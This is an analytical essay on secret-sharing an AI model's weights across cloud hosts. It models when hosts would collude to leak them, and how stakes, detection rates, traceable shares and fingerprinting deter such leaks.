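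Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55, times research computing to the power 0.45. If stolen weights did the work of three extra research staffs, each the size of the rival's own, the rival would have four times as much labour. With the same computing, it would progress 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. To go four times as fast, it would also need four times the computing, which large cloud companies can supply more easily than most thieves can.

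The competitor's gain depends on how far behind it is. If its own models are nearly as good, the stolen ones add little. If a frontier model would earn it an extra $5 billion a year and the weights let it have one six months sooner, they are worth $2.5 billion. In the running example, that is less than the $3.6 billion in future margins that the competitor and its partner would forfeit, $1.8 billion each. The leak would become profitable if a frontier model would earn the competitor more than an extra $7.2 billion a year, even if the partner had no use for the weights and only took a payment.

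A developer could therefore face more risk from one rival among its hosts than from several firms that only rent out machines. If it must use a rival, it can at least choose other hosts that have a lot to lose.

### Hosts that own the developer's stock

The same cloud companies own large parts of the developers they host. Lichtenberg gives their stakes in Anthropic at the time it went public. Microsoft reportedly held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *据报微软持有OpenAI约27%股份 投资时估值约1350亿美元* (2026), but that stake may have changed since.

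| Shareholder | Developer | Stake | Value | Loss if the developer's value falls 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6% | $161 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.4% | $147 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | about 27% | about $135 billion | $1.4 billion |

Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake in Anthropic to 23.6% if it converted them all. The shares carry no votes, but they can still lose value.

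For each of these companies, a fall of less than 1% in the developer's value would wipe out a $1 billion cut of a leak. If D is the value that the developer loses and s is the fraction of it that the host owns, the honesty condition becomes:

V + sD ≥ g

The stake works like a bond, but it can also penalize the host for a leak that nobody traces. The host forfeits V only if someone traces the leak to it, while its shares lose value whenever the leak harms the developer. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic. A leak that took $10 billion off Anthropic's value, less than 1% of the total, would cost them $2.8 billion.

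A stake in the developer discourages a host from publishing the weights much more than from selling them secretly. Suppose the host in the running example owns 1% of a developer worth $100 billion. If it publishes the weights, customers can get the model elsewhere, and the developer might lose 40% of its value. The host's shares would then lose $400 million, which reduces a $1 billion gain to $600 million. If it sells the weights to one foreign government that was never going to be a customer, the developer might lose only 2% of its value. The host would then lose $20 million and keep $980 million of the same gain. At a discount factor of 0.9, the annual margin needed to keep the host honest falls from $111 million to $67 million for publication, but only to $109 million for the sale.

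Shareholders that also supply the developer have a further reason not to harm it. Microsoft received $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of its total (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). If a leak shrank OpenAI's business, Microsoft would lose some of that revenue whether or not anyone suspected it of the leak.

Lending to a developer gives a supplier a weaker incentive than owning its shares, because a shareholder loses whenever the developer's value falls, while a lender that holds its notes to maturity loses only if the developer can't repay. The chip company Broadcom, for example, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent for chips, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

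A host can also weaken the effect of its stake by selling shares before the leak, although nobody could sell $161 billion of stock unnoticed. Competition between the host and the developer is a bigger problem. For every dollar that Anthropic's value falls, Amazon's stake loses 14.6 cents. If Amazon's own AI business gained 20 cents of that dollar by winning customers, Amazon would have a net gain of 5.4 cents. A stake gives a competing host a reason to protect the developer only if the fraction it owns is larger than the fraction of the developer's losses it would capture.

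### What a state might pay

All the limits so far assume a buyer that wants to make or save money. A government might want the weights for spying, weapons research or surveillance, and these uses don't produce revenue that would cap the price. Banerjee notes that anyone with the weights can train away the model's safety measures, which a customer of the public service can't do.

A state also has worse alternatives to buying leaked weights than a company does. If it uses the public interface, the developer can read its requests and cut it off. American developers already block some countries, and the NSA, CISA and FBI describe a grey market of intermediaries that Chinese companies use to get around the restrictions. A distilled copy may lack the abilities the state most wants, and a state short of chips or expertise may be unable to train its own model. The most a buyer would pay is the difference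 in value between the weights and its next-best option, so a state could be willing to pay far more than a company.

Expectations about AI progress could raise the payment further. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. A government that took this seriously might pay more for a few months' lead than any company could afford.

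But the hosts may get much less than a state is willing to pay. Banerjee expects that only countries in the race to build advanced AI would buy, which leaves the hosts with few competing bidders. A state can also try to steal the weights, and it won't pay the hosts more than a successful theft would cost. Secret sharing raises that cost because the state's hackers must break into t hosts instead of one, so better protection against hackers can increase the bribe a state would offer the hosts.

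Hosts also face the greatest legal risk when the buyer is a hostile government. A firm that secretly sold a frontier model to one would risk criminal charges against its executives and the loss of its government contracts, and it would want compensation for both. A host that answers to the buying state faces much less of this risk and may have no choice about handing over its share. A developer that fears a particular government should have fewer than t hosts within that government's reach, because a realistic hosting margin is unlikely to match what a determined state could offer.

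## Detecting a leak and tracing it to a host

The basic condition assumes that the developer traces every leak before the next year's payment. A secret leak may take years to surface, and until then the guilty hosts keep collecting their margins.

### The cost of slow detection

Let q be the chance each year that someone discovers a past leak and traces it to the host. A host that leaks this year takes its cut g. It survives to collect next year's margin with probability 1 − q, the following year's with probability (1 − q)², and so on. Its future margins are therefore worth

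δ(1 − q)π + δ²(1 − q)²π + … = δ(1 − q)π/(1 − δ(1 − q))

An honest host's future margins are worth δπ/(1 − δ). The leak puts the difference at risk. Over a common denominator, the numerator of that difference is δπ[1 − δ(1 − q) − (1 − q)(1 − δ)], and everything in the bracket cancels except q. The host stays honest if

δqπ/[(1 − δ)(1 − δ(1 − q))] ≥ g

This is an extension of the basic condition, not a published result about hosts. When q is 1, it reduces to the basic condition.

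In the running example, with a detection rate of 0.1, the numerator is 0.9 × 0.1 × $200 million, or $18 million, and the denominator is 0.1 × 0.19, or 0.019. The host therefore has $947 million at risk, which is too little to deter it from taking a $1 billion cut. With a detection rate of 0.2, it has $1,286 million at risk and stays honest. The break-even detection rate is one in nine, or about 0.11.

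| Detection rate q | Income at risk with a $200 million margin | Smallest margin that deters a $1 billion cut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | $305 million | $656 million |
| 0.05 | $621 million | $322 million |
| 0.10 | $947 million | $211 million |
| 0.20 | $1,286 million | $156 million |
| 0.50 | $1,636 million | $122 million |
| 1.00 | $1,800 million | $111 million |

Better detection can replace some of the margin, but with diminishing returns. Raising q from 0.1 to 0.2 saves the developer $56 million a year per host, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 saves only $11 million.

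Nobody has measured q for leaked weights. Price-fixing cartels offer a rough comparison, since they are also secret agreements between firms. Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008), in *Cartels*, estimated that a European cartel had a 12.9% to 13.3% chance of detection each year. They cite an earlier American estimate of at most 13% to 17%. A rate of 13% would put $1,078 million at risk in the running example, which is barely enough.

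The true detection rate for leaks is probably lower, because both estimates cover only cartels that the authorities caught. A cartel also has to keep overcharging for years, whereas hosts can copy their shares onto one machine in an afternoon. If half of all leaks left no evidence and the rest had a 13% chance of detection each year, the host would have only $539 million at risk.

The formula also assumes that the chance of detection stays the same forever. If investigators stop looking after three years, perhaps because newer models have replaced the stolen one, a detection rate of 0.2 puts $806 million at risk instead of $1,286 million.

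### Fines and lost customers

A host may lose more than its business with the developer. Suppose it also pays a fine F in the year when someone traces the leak to it. The condition becomes:

[δq/(1 − δ(1 − q))] × [π/(1 − δ) + F] ≥ g

The first bracket is the present value of a dollar the host will lose when it is caught. At a detection rate of 0.1, that is 47 cents, so a fine of $111 million would close the gap in the running example. At a rate of 0.02, it is 15 cents, and the fine would have to be $4.6 billion, which many hosts couldn't pay.

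The same discount applies to a bond. When q is 0.1, a $1 billion bond adds only $474 million to the host's expected loss, though the simpler condition V + B ≥ g counts the bond in full. Breach clauses can set the size of the fine, but they don't speed up detection.

Lost business with other customers adds to π. If discovery would also make the host lose $50 million a year from customers who no longer trust it, then at a detection rate of 0.1 the host has $1,184 million at risk and stays honest.

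### Public leaks and secret leaks

The detection rate depends on what the hosts do with the weights. If they publish them, the developer finds out almost at once, since it can download the file. It could probably recognise its model even if the hosts had altered it. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) describes a test that measures how widely the weights vary in each layer's attention matrices, which the model uses to relate words to each other. The pattern across layers survives extensive further training. The test produced evidence that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Qwen 2.5 14B instead of training it from scratch.

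That test requires access to the model's weights. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of such methods, explains that tests on a model's behaviour, such as Banerjee's secret passphrase, need only its answers to carefully chosen prompts. If a host or a buyer uses the stolen model only inside its own firm, the developer can neither inspect the weights nor prompt the model, and will probably learn of the leak only if an employee talks or the buyer resells its copy.

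Even for a public service, the developer needs a large supply of passphrases. As *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) notes, proving ownership with a passphrase can reveal it, and other operators can then filter it out.

Discovering a leak is also easier than tracing it. Suppose a secret leak has a 20% chance of surfacing each year, and investigators then have a 50% chance of identifying the host. If they get only one chance, when the leak surfaces, the host has half of $1,286 million at risk, or $643 million. Multiplying the two probabilities and using a q of 0.1 in the formula would overstate the amount at risk, at $947 million, because that calculation includes a new chance to identify the host every year.

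If the leaked weights are published, discovery is certain, so the host's expected loss is V times the chance of being identified. In the running example, that chance must be at least 56% to deter the host from leaking for a $1 billion cut.

Publication can also end the hosts' income even if nobody identifies the leaker. Once anyone can download the model, the developer has no reason to pay extra to keep it secret, although it may still need the same hosts for its next model. If publication destroys 30% of a host's future margins, a 37% chance of being identified is enough to deter it from leaking. If publication destroys at least 56%, the developer doesn't need to identify anyone.

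### Whom to dismiss

Rebuilt weights don't show who rebuilt them. In the 2 of 3 example, hosts A and B recover the number 7 from their shares, and so do A and C. If the weights came from the hosts, the developer knows that at least two of the three took part, but not which ones. In a 2 of 5 scheme, as many as three hosts could be innocent.

Accusations from other hosts may not reliably identify the host responsible for a leak. Gong, Kate and colleagues point out in *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing* that in a threshold scheme, t colluding hosts can frame any other host, because the hosts are interchangeable.

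One response is to dismiss every host as soon as a leak surfaces. The developer then doesn't need to trace the leak, so q is just the chance of discovering it. But honest hosts lose their business whenever someone else leaks the weights, and the developer's own network is an obvious place for that to happen. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, on the day the company announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They reportedly got to use the model, which is much less serious than getting its weights, but if a similar failure exposed the weights of a secret-shared model, its hosts could lose their contracts.

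Let ε be the yearly chance that a leak from elsewhere surfaces and the developer dismisses everyone. Even an honest host then receives next year's payment only with probability 1 − ε, so δ(1 − ε) replaces δ throughout the condition. In the running example, an ε of 5% lowers the effective discount factor from 0.9 to 0.855 and an honest host's future margins from $1.8 billion to $1.18 billion. The break-even discovery rate rises from 0.11 to 0.45. If ε is above 7.4%, the host will leak even if the developer is certain to discover it within the year, because the host expects to lose the business soon anyway.

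The alternative is to dismiss only hosts that the developer can prove were involved. Honest hosts then don't risk losing business over other hosts' leaks, but guilty hosts keep theirs if the developer can't prove their involvement. The table compares the two rules when a leak has a 50% chance of being discovered each year and investigators get one chance to trace it.

| Rule | Circumstances | Income at risk |
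| --- | --- | --- |
| Dismiss every host | No leaks from elsewhere | $1,636 million |
| Dismiss every host | 2% yearly chance of a leak from elsewhere | $1,337 million |
| Dismiss every host | 5% yearly chance | $1,030 million |
| Dismiss every host | 10% yearly chance | $716 million |
| Dismiss proven leakers | Tracing succeeds 25% of the time | $409 million |
| Dismiss proven leakers | Tracing succeeds 50% of the time | $818 million |
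| Dismiss proven leakers | Tracing succeeds 75% of the time | $1,227 million |

If there is a 5% chance that the weights leak from somewhere other than the hosts, dismissing every host after a leak deters more than dismissing only the host it is traced to, unless tracing succeeds at least 63% of the time. A developer whose own security is poor benefits much less from dismissing every host.

The developer could also dismiss individual hosts on weaker evidence. For example, a strict standard of proof with a detection rate of 0.15 and no wrongful dismissals would put $1,149 million at risk. A looser standard with a detection rate of 0.3 and a 3% chance each year of wrongly dismissing an honest host would put only $1,061 million at risk. Wrongful dismissals weaken deterrence because they make honesty less valuable.

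### Punishing hosts that are probably innocent

Economists have studied collective punishment in cartels, whose members often can't tell whether one of them has cheated. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models several firms that agree to restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm sees only its own output and the market price. A low price could mean that a member has secretly produced more or that demand was weak.

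The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all raise output to the level each would choose without a cartel, keep it there for a fixed number of periods, and then restrict it again. A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes a price war more likely. The agreement holds if the expected loss from that added risk is at least as large as the firm's gain from a small increase in output.

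No firm cheats in this equilibrium, but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. The firms know that weak demand is to blame, but they carry out the punishment anyway because each would start to overproduce if low prices went unpunished. In Green and Porter's example, there is a 2.5% chance each week of triggering a war, which leads to about one ten-week war a year. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s.

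A developer that dismisses all its hosts faces the same problem. After a leak, it may think its own network was the likely source, but if it forgives the hosts every time, they can leak the weights and blame the network.

The cartel's punishments are temporary, which limits the harm to innocent firms. A developer could likewise suspend its hosts and take them back later, but the suspension would have to be very long. In Green and Porter's model, a firm that cheats gains one period's extra profit, whereas a host's cut in the running example equals five years of margins. Suppose the hosts publish the weights and the developer notices at once. With no leaks from elsewhere, an eight-year suspension would deter them. With a 5% yearly chance of a leak from elsewhere, the suspension would have to last fifteen years, which is almost as harsh as a permanent ban.

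The threat to replace every host is also harder to believe. In a price war, no firm gains by restricting its output while the others flood the market, so each has a reason to carry out the punishment. But a developer that thinks its hosts are innocent may prefer to keep them, especially since replacing all of them at once is much harder than replacing one.

Green and Porter assume that the firms cannot single out a suspect for punishment. Collective punishment may also be unavoidable when everyone sees what happened but not who did it. *Collusion and Price Rigidity* (Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico, 2002) gives the example of an auction that announces the winning bid but not the winner. A developer can easily stop buying from a single host, so it lacks only evidence of which host leaked.

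### Traceable secret sharing

Cryptographers have designed shares that can provide such evidence. Goyal, Song and Srinivasan introduced the idea in 2021 in *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*. They imagine a buyer who offers each host $100 for its share and a way to scramble the share so that no one can prove who sold it. A host that sees no risk of punishment might as well sell. Once the buyer has enough scrambled shares, a program called a reconstruction box recovers the secret from them.

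In this scheme, each share contains random strings that only its host knows. The owner of the secret keeps a scrambled version of each string, which lets the owner recognise the string but not work it out. If the owner can later produce one of the strings, a judge can conclude that the host leaked its share.

To extract a string, the owner needs the buyer's program, the scrambled shares and the scrambling method. The owner runs the program many times with different made-up shares for the other hosts, and pieces the string together from the answers. The researchers prove that the owner will catch a seller with a probability that depends on how well the program works, and that a dishonest owner has almost no chance of framing an honest host. Their main theorem requires a threshold of at least four, so it doesn't cover a 2-of-3 scheme.

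The scheme would be hard to use for AI models because the length of a share grows with the square of the secret's length, and hosts can't compute with the shares in the usual way. Goyal and colleagues offer a separate protocol for computing, but the client must prepare in advance scrambled tables for every step of the calculation.

*Traceable Secret Sharing* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem, 2024) shows how to trace almost ordinary Shamir shares. Hosts A, B and C normally hold the heights of a line at x = 1, 2 and 3. In the traceable version, the owner gives each host a random x from an enormous range, and that x serves as a hidden label.

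The earlier example, with the line 7 + 3x and arithmetic modulo 11, is enough to show how the tracing works. Suppose B's label is 4, so its share is 7 + 12 = 19, or 8 modulo 11. B sells a program that contains this share and returns the secret when the buyer adds one more share. The owner gets hold of the program and tests it with invented shares:

1. It enters a height of 0 at x = 1. The program draws the line through that point and B's hidden point, and returns the height at x = 0, which is 1.
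2. It enters a height of 1 at x = 1. The program returns 6.
3. Raising the height by 1 has changed the answer by 5. A hidden label z changes it by z/(z − 1), and modulo 11 only z = 4 gives 5. The share inside the program is B's.

The owner needs more tests when there are more hidden shares, but the principle is the same. The method also works on programs that sometimes give wrong answers, and an extended version prevents the owner from framing an honest host. Each share consists of two numbers instead of one. A host could probably use the same label for every weight, and would then need hardly any extra storage and could still add shares as before.

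Later work has found gaps in these guarantees. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) shows that programs that escape all the earlier tracing methods are easy to build, and it presents stronger schemes. *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) describes the 2025 paper's model as one in which a program may work only with the shares of particular hosts. *TSS-PV* (Luong, Park and colleagues, 2025) warns that a program able to check whether shares are genuine can reject the invented ones that the owner uses for tracing.

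Even a perfect version of these schemes would not help once t hosts have rebuilt the weights, because those hosts can then sell the weights without including any share. Boneh and colleagues write that this "perfectly hides their identity", and Goyal and colleagues call the idea "meaningless" in that case.

Traceable shares are useful against an outsider who buys shares from hosts one at a time. The developer can pose as a buyer, so a host that gets an offer from a stranger can't be sure the offer isn't a trap. Hosts that want to leak would be safer dealing directly with one another. To deter such deals, the developer might need evidence from a participant. In *Secret Sharing with Snitching*, Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024) study schemes that let one colluder prove another's guilt.

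### Marking each group's copy

Cryptographers have made progress on a related problem in which t hosts do act together. In threshold decryption, any t of n parties can decrypt a message by combining their keys. Boneh, Partap and Rotem, in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, note that in existing systems t parties can sell a decryption key that reveals nothing about who made it. They make such keys traceable, which is possible because different keys can decrypt the same message.

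A developer might similarly give each group of hosts a slightly different version of the model. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* considers the case where every host has the whole model, and each host gets a version with its own passphrases. In a 2 of 3 arrangement, the developer could instead make one version for A and B, one for A and C, and one for B and C, and split each version between the two hosts in that pair. If A and B pooled their shares, they would get only their pair's version, which would identify them if it leaked. The developer could keep a separately marked version on its own network, so that a theft there wouldn't look like a leak by the hosts.

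This design is possible but not established, and the hosts could attack it. They might remove the marks by training the model further. If all three hosts colluded, they could also compare their versions to find the differences. *Scalable Fingerprinting* warns that giving hosts different versions exposes the marks to collusion.

The number of versions also grows quickly. With seven hosts and a threshold of three, there are 35 possible groups, and each host would have to store shares of 15 versions. The developer could reduce this by letting only some groups run the model. Gong and colleagues arrange seven hosts in seven groups of three so that any two hosts are together in exactly one group. If a single group leaks and investigators identify two of its members, they also know the third. The researchers prove that their kind of deterrence scheme can't fully protect innocent hosts from blame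 unless the groups have a structure like this.

With these seven groups, the developer would need only seven versions, and each host would store shares of three. Any two groups have one member in common, so it would take five hosts to obtain two versions to compare, instead of four in the ordinary scheme. However, the service would be more fragile. Three host failures can stop the model if they hit certain combinations of hosts, whereas an ordinary 3 of 7 scheme keeps running until five hosts fail.

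Because the developer makes every version, a court might suspect that the developer leaked a marked copy itself. That suspicion could prevent the developer from collecting a fine or a bond, but the developer could still stop buying from the three hosts that the mark identifies.

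## Repeated dealing among the hosts themselves

The group condition assumes that t hosts can agree on a leak and carry it out. But each has to give up its share before it can be sure the others will do the same. A host that collects the missing shares and holds back its own will be the only one with the weights. Cryptographers have studied this problem since 2004, although they wanted to help the holders of shares rebuild a secret, not stop them.

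### Why selfish holders keep their shares

Halpern and Teague began the study of rational secret sharing, in which the holders are selfish rather than honest or malicious. Each holder wants above all to learn the secret, and secondarily for as few others as possible to learn it. To rebuild the secret, they all broadcast their shares simultaneously.

In a 3-of-3 scheme, a holder has no good reason to broadcast its share. If the other two broadcast, the holder learns the secret anyway, and staying silent keeps the secret from them. If only one of them broadcasts, the holder's share would let the silent one learn the secret. If neither does, broadcasting makes no difference. Silence is therefore never worse than broadcasting and sometimes better, so nobody broadcasts.

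Gordon and Katz (2006) point out in *Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited* that the number of holders taking part also matters. Everyone staying silent is always a Nash equilibrium. Everyone broadcasting their share is also an equilibrium if more than t holders take part, because the others can rebuild the secret even if one holder stays silent. It is not an equilibrium if exactly t take part, since each of them could gain by staying silent.

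Sending the information over many rounds doesn't help if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody sends anything useful in that round, so nobody does in the round before, and the exchange never starts. Halpern and Teague prove this for any procedure with a known limit on its length, including procedures for swapping secrets fairly.

Their solution hides which round will reveal the secret. Suppose each of three holders tosses a coin that lands heads 30% of the time, and a joint computation reveals only whether the number of heads is odd. If it is odd, every holder with heads broadcasts its share. Either all three have heads and learn the secret, or one holder broadcasts alone and nobody learns it. If only one holder broadcasts, or the number of heads is even, the dealer issues fresh shares and they try again.

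A holder that has heads and learns that the number of heads is odd can't tell whether it alone has heads or all three do. The chance that all three do is 0.3²/(0.3² + 0.7²), or about 16%. If it stays silent, it has a 16% chance of becoming the sole owner. Otherwise the others notice the missing broadcast and stop for good. Suppose the secret is worth $1 billion to each holder if all three have it, and $5 billion to a sole owner. Staying silent then earns the holder $0.78 billion on average, less than the $1 billion it would eventually get by broadcasting. The holders need about 37 attempts on average, and whoever chooses the coin's bias has to know roughly how much sole ownership is worth.

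Halpern and Teague believed that no such protocol could work for two holders, and theirs had the dealer issue new shares for every attempt. Gordon and Katz gave a protocol that works for two holders, in which the dealer often shares a fake secret that the holders can recognise only after rebuilding it. They also showed how the holders can do without the dealer once they have their initial shares.

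### When rebuilding the secret is the offence

In this research, the holders cooperate by rebuilding the secret, which is what hosts of an AI model must not do. Distrust among hosts therefore protects the developer, and a protocol that overcomes it could help them leak the weights. Hosts that plan a secret sale have the most reason to distrust each other, because a buyer will pay more for an exclusive copy.

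But some hosts don't mind if their partner gets the weights too. *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019) argues that the holders' behaviour depends on what they gain from the secret, and that in some settings they will naturally reveal their shares. A host that wants the model only for its own staff saves just as much if a firm in another line of business also has a copy. The exchange problem therefore protects the developer mainly against secret sales and against hosts that compete with each other.

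Hosts that distrust each other could also use the cryptographers' methods. They already have the software to compute jointly on shares, so they might run a protocol like Gordon and Katz's without the developer. They could first swap encrypted copies of their shares, then use the protocol to exchange only the short decryption keys. Each host would still need proof that the encrypted file it received was genuine. This is a possible construction, not a published attack.

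A cruder method is for the hosts to swap their files in a hundred pieces, so that a cheat is never more than one piece ahead. In theory, the exchange would never start if both hosts know which piece is last, because each would expect the other to withhold that piece, then the one before it, and so on back to the first. But a host missing 1% of the weights could probably repair the model with some further training, so its partner would gain little by withholding the last piece.

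Hosts could also put up deposits. Friolo, Massacci and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptographic and Financial Fairness*, compare protocols in which a party that takes the result and leaves forfeits money to the others. They find that tying up the deposit can cost a party up to 0.49% of the amount deposited, or $4.9 million on $1 billion. That would hardly discourage a leak worth billions. The need for secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because these protocols record deposits on a public ledger such as Bitcoin's, where a sudden $1 billion deposit would attract attention.

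### What changes when the exchange repeats

Maleka, Shareef and Rangan (2008), in *Rational Secret Sharing with Repeated Games*, were the first to study holders who rebuild one secret after another. Repetition removes the need for coin tosses, because holders can punish a cheat in later rounds. Nojoumian and Stinson, in *Socio-Rational Secret Sharing as a New Direction in Rational Cryptography*, describe the two punishments used in the 2008 paper. In the first, everyone stops revealing shares for good after one holder cheats, which also hurts the innocent. In the second, the others refuse to send the cheat their shares for the next k secrets. Under this temporary punishment, a holder may cheat over a valuable secret and accept being shut out of k less valuable ones.

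Hosts are in a similar position if the developer gives the same firms shares of a new model every year. Suppose A and B each gain $1 billion from a model that both have, while a sole owner gains $1.4 billion. Cheating brings an extra $0.4 billion once and ends the swaps. If the developer has a chance q each year of discovering the leaks and dismissing both hosts, they can trust each other as long as

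δ(1 − q) ≥ 0.4/(0.4 + 1.0) = 0.29

With a discount factor of 0.9, this holds unless q is above 68%.

Repeated leaks also make honesty harder to secure. If further leaks don't raise the chance of being caught, a host that has leaked one model has no reason not to leak the next. It then compares a career of leaking, worth (π + g)/(1 − δ(1 − q)), with a career of honesty, worth π/(1 − δ). It stays honest if

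qδπ/(1 − δ) ≥ g, which is the same as qV ≥ g

In the running example, the detection rate has to be at least 56%, compared with 11% when the host can leak only once. The rate actually needed is probably between the two, because each new leak gives investigators another chance. A developer could make repeated leaks harder to sustain by changing some of its hosts with each model, but the departing hosts would have less future income to lose.

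Nojoumian and Stinson replace punishment with reputation. Each holder has a public score between −1 and 1. The score starts at 0, rises when the holder reveals its share and falls when it doesn't. The dealer favours holders with high scores. For example, it might draw half of each group from reputable holders, 30% from newcomers and 20% from those with bad records. In their model, revealing the share is the best choice whatever the others do.

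That result depends on how much the holders care about their reputations. With two holders, the key step requires that twice the value of the reputation at stake exceed the value of learning the secret plus half the weight they place on keeping it exclusive. Nojoumian and Stinson assume that reputation matters far more than the secret. A developer can't assume this about its hosts, because it needs to find out whether V is larger than g.

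A developer could still give more work to hosts with long, clean records, but such records are weak evidence. Everyone in Nojoumian and Stinson's scheme sees who reveals a share, whereas the developer knows only whether a leak has been traced to a host. At a detection rate of 0.1 per year, a host that leaked five years ago still has a 59% chance of a clean record. Giving known cheats a second chance is also riskier when the offence is a leak, since the developer can't get the weights back.

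Wang, Wang and Xu (2012), in *Repeated rational secret sharing, revisited*, describe four punishment strategies for an endless series of secrets and show that some of them restore cooperation. They also find that cooperation is impossible when the number of secrets is finite and the holders know everything about one another. Ntemos, Pikramenos and Kalouptsidis (2021), in *Dynamic Information Sharing and Punishment Strategies*, find the same contrast between endless and finite games in a model of agents deciding whether to share noisy observations.

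If hosts know which model will be the last, they find it harder to trust each other in a series of leaks. But they also have less reason to stay honest towards the developer, so a fixed end is a poor way to prevent collusion. Wang and colleagues also find that cooperation returns in the finite game when holders are of different types and each is unsure of the others' types. If host A thinks host B may be a firm that always returns a favour, A may keep its side of the bargain to preserve B's goodwill, even with only a few models left.

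### Hosts that do business elsewhere

The hosts need to rebuild the weights of a single valuable model only once, so they may have no later swap in which to punish a cheat. But they may have other business with each other. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, identify conditions under which firms that meet in several markets find it easier to collude. A firm that cheats in one market risks retaliation in all of them, so the profits it could lose in one can help sustain an agreement in another. Sekiguchi (2015), in *Multimarket Contact under Demand Fluctuations*, says they showed that such contact never hinders collusion and sometimes helps it.

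Sekiguchi's model has two firms that set prices in several markets with changing demand. If the firms are moderately patient, each additional market almost always raises the profit per market that they can sustain. Very impatient firms can't collude however many markets they share, and very patient firms can collude fully even if they share only one. The model assumes that each firm can see what the other has done. This usually holds for hosts, since each soon knows whether its partner has delivered a working share or paid what it owes.

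In the earlier example of a $2.5 billion leak, host A's share is $2.0 billion and host C's is $0.5 billion, but the buyer pays the whole sum to one of them. If C receives the money, it owes A $2.0 billion. At a discount factor of 0.9, C will pay only if it would otherwise lose other business with A worth at least $222 million a year in profit. If A receives the money, it owes C only $0.5 billion, and $56 million a year in profit from other business with C is enough. The hosts therefore need less trust if the one with the larger share collects the money.

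Two large cloud companies could plausibly have that much at stake in shared customers, network links or leased data centres. C must also be willing to stop doing business with A if A cheats, even though C would lose money too. A developer choosing hosts should ask how much the hosts earn from one another, as well as whether they have the same owner.

*Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026), a study of academic peer review, shows how repeated contact can make even strangers keep corrupt bargains. It models researchers who recruit each other on social media, ask to review each other's papers and promise high scores. If two of them deal only once, each prefers to write an honest review, because an inflated one takes effort, risks a penalty and doesn't change the score the other gives in return. Both expect this, so neither enters the bargain, however valuable a publication is.

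Real conferences recur every few months, authors see the reviews of their own papers, and the recruitment groups remember who kept a promise. Xing and Brian prove that if colluders stop cooperating for good after a betrayal, the bargain holds exactly when the discount factor is at least what a colluder gives up by cooperating divided by the benefit received. If a researcher loses 30 units a round by inflating reviews and the favours returned are worth 100, a discount factor of 0.3 is enough. The colluders are using the developer's trigger strategy to punish cheating among themselves.

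In the same model, proposing a collusive deal is risky because the offer gives the other party evidence, which they may report. If W is the gain from a successful partnership and L is the loss from being reported, the offer is worthwhile only if the chance of finding a willing partner is at least L/(W + L).

For a host in the running example, L is the $1.8 billion in future margins that it would lose if the developer dropped it for proposing a leak. At a detection rate of 0.1, a $1 billion share of the proceeds exceeds the expected loss from a completed leak by only $53 million. The host would therefore have to be 97% sure that its partner would go along before proposing a leak was worth the risk, or 63% sure if its share were $2 billion. Hosts that have worked together for years are more likely than strangers to have that confidence.

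A developer can lower their confidence by rewarding hosts that report an offer. *More is Merrier* (Gong, Henry and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to servers that answer private database queries. In the running example, a reward of more than $53 million would exceed what an invited host expects to gain from a $1 billion cut.

The developer may also be able to make the hosts' promises to each other harder to check. Xing and Brian find that assigning reviewers partly at random undermines collusion, because a researcher can't tell whether a partner never asked for the paper or asked and didn't get it. In rational secret sharing, dealers sign the shares so that nobody can pass off a false one. The developer should instead avoid giving hosts signatures that they can show each other. Without them, three hosts in a 3-of-5 scheme who pooled their shares and got nonsense would know that someone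 had cheated but not who. With a fourth host's share, they could find out by trying each set of three. But the checks that protect users from false results may also let hosts prove that their shares are real.

### Honest hosting as one equilibrium among several

A leak can be an equilibrium even when every group of hosts would earn more by staying honest. Suppose each host in a 2-of-3 scheme has a continuation value of $1.8 billion, a leak is worth $2.0 billion in total, and the developer discovers every leak immediately and dismisses all three hosts. Any two hosts that leaked would together forfeit $3.6 billion to gain $2.0 billion, so the group condition holds.

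Now suppose A expects B and C to leak with or without it. A will then expect to lose its contract either way. If the hosts that leak split the proceeds equally, A gets $667 million by joining and nothing by refusing. B and C face the same choice if each expects the other two to leak. All three may therefore leak, although each would have been $1.13 billion better off if they had all stayed honest. Similarly, depositors in a bank run withdraw their money because others are withdrawing theirs.

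This equilibrium exists because two hosts can leak the weights without the third. It resembles the equilibrium in which more than t holders all broadcast their shares. In a 3 of 3 scheme, any host could stop the leak by refusing to take part, and none would accept less than $1.8 billion to join.

Talking to one another could help the hosts stay honest here. If B and C agree not to leak, A can't leak the weights alone, and B and C keep their contracts. But if the leak were worth more than $3.6 billion, the hosts could use the same conversation to plan it. A ban on contact between hosts would prevent some leaks but make panics harder to stop.

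If its tracing is good enough, a developer can avoid the panic by dismissing only the hosts it can prove were involved. It could also promise to keep any host that reports a planned leak. A would then keep $1.8 billion by reporting B and C, instead of getting $667 million by joining them. The promise should cover only reports made before the hosts rebuild the weights. Otherwise a host could leak the weights, then report its partners and keep both the money and the contract.

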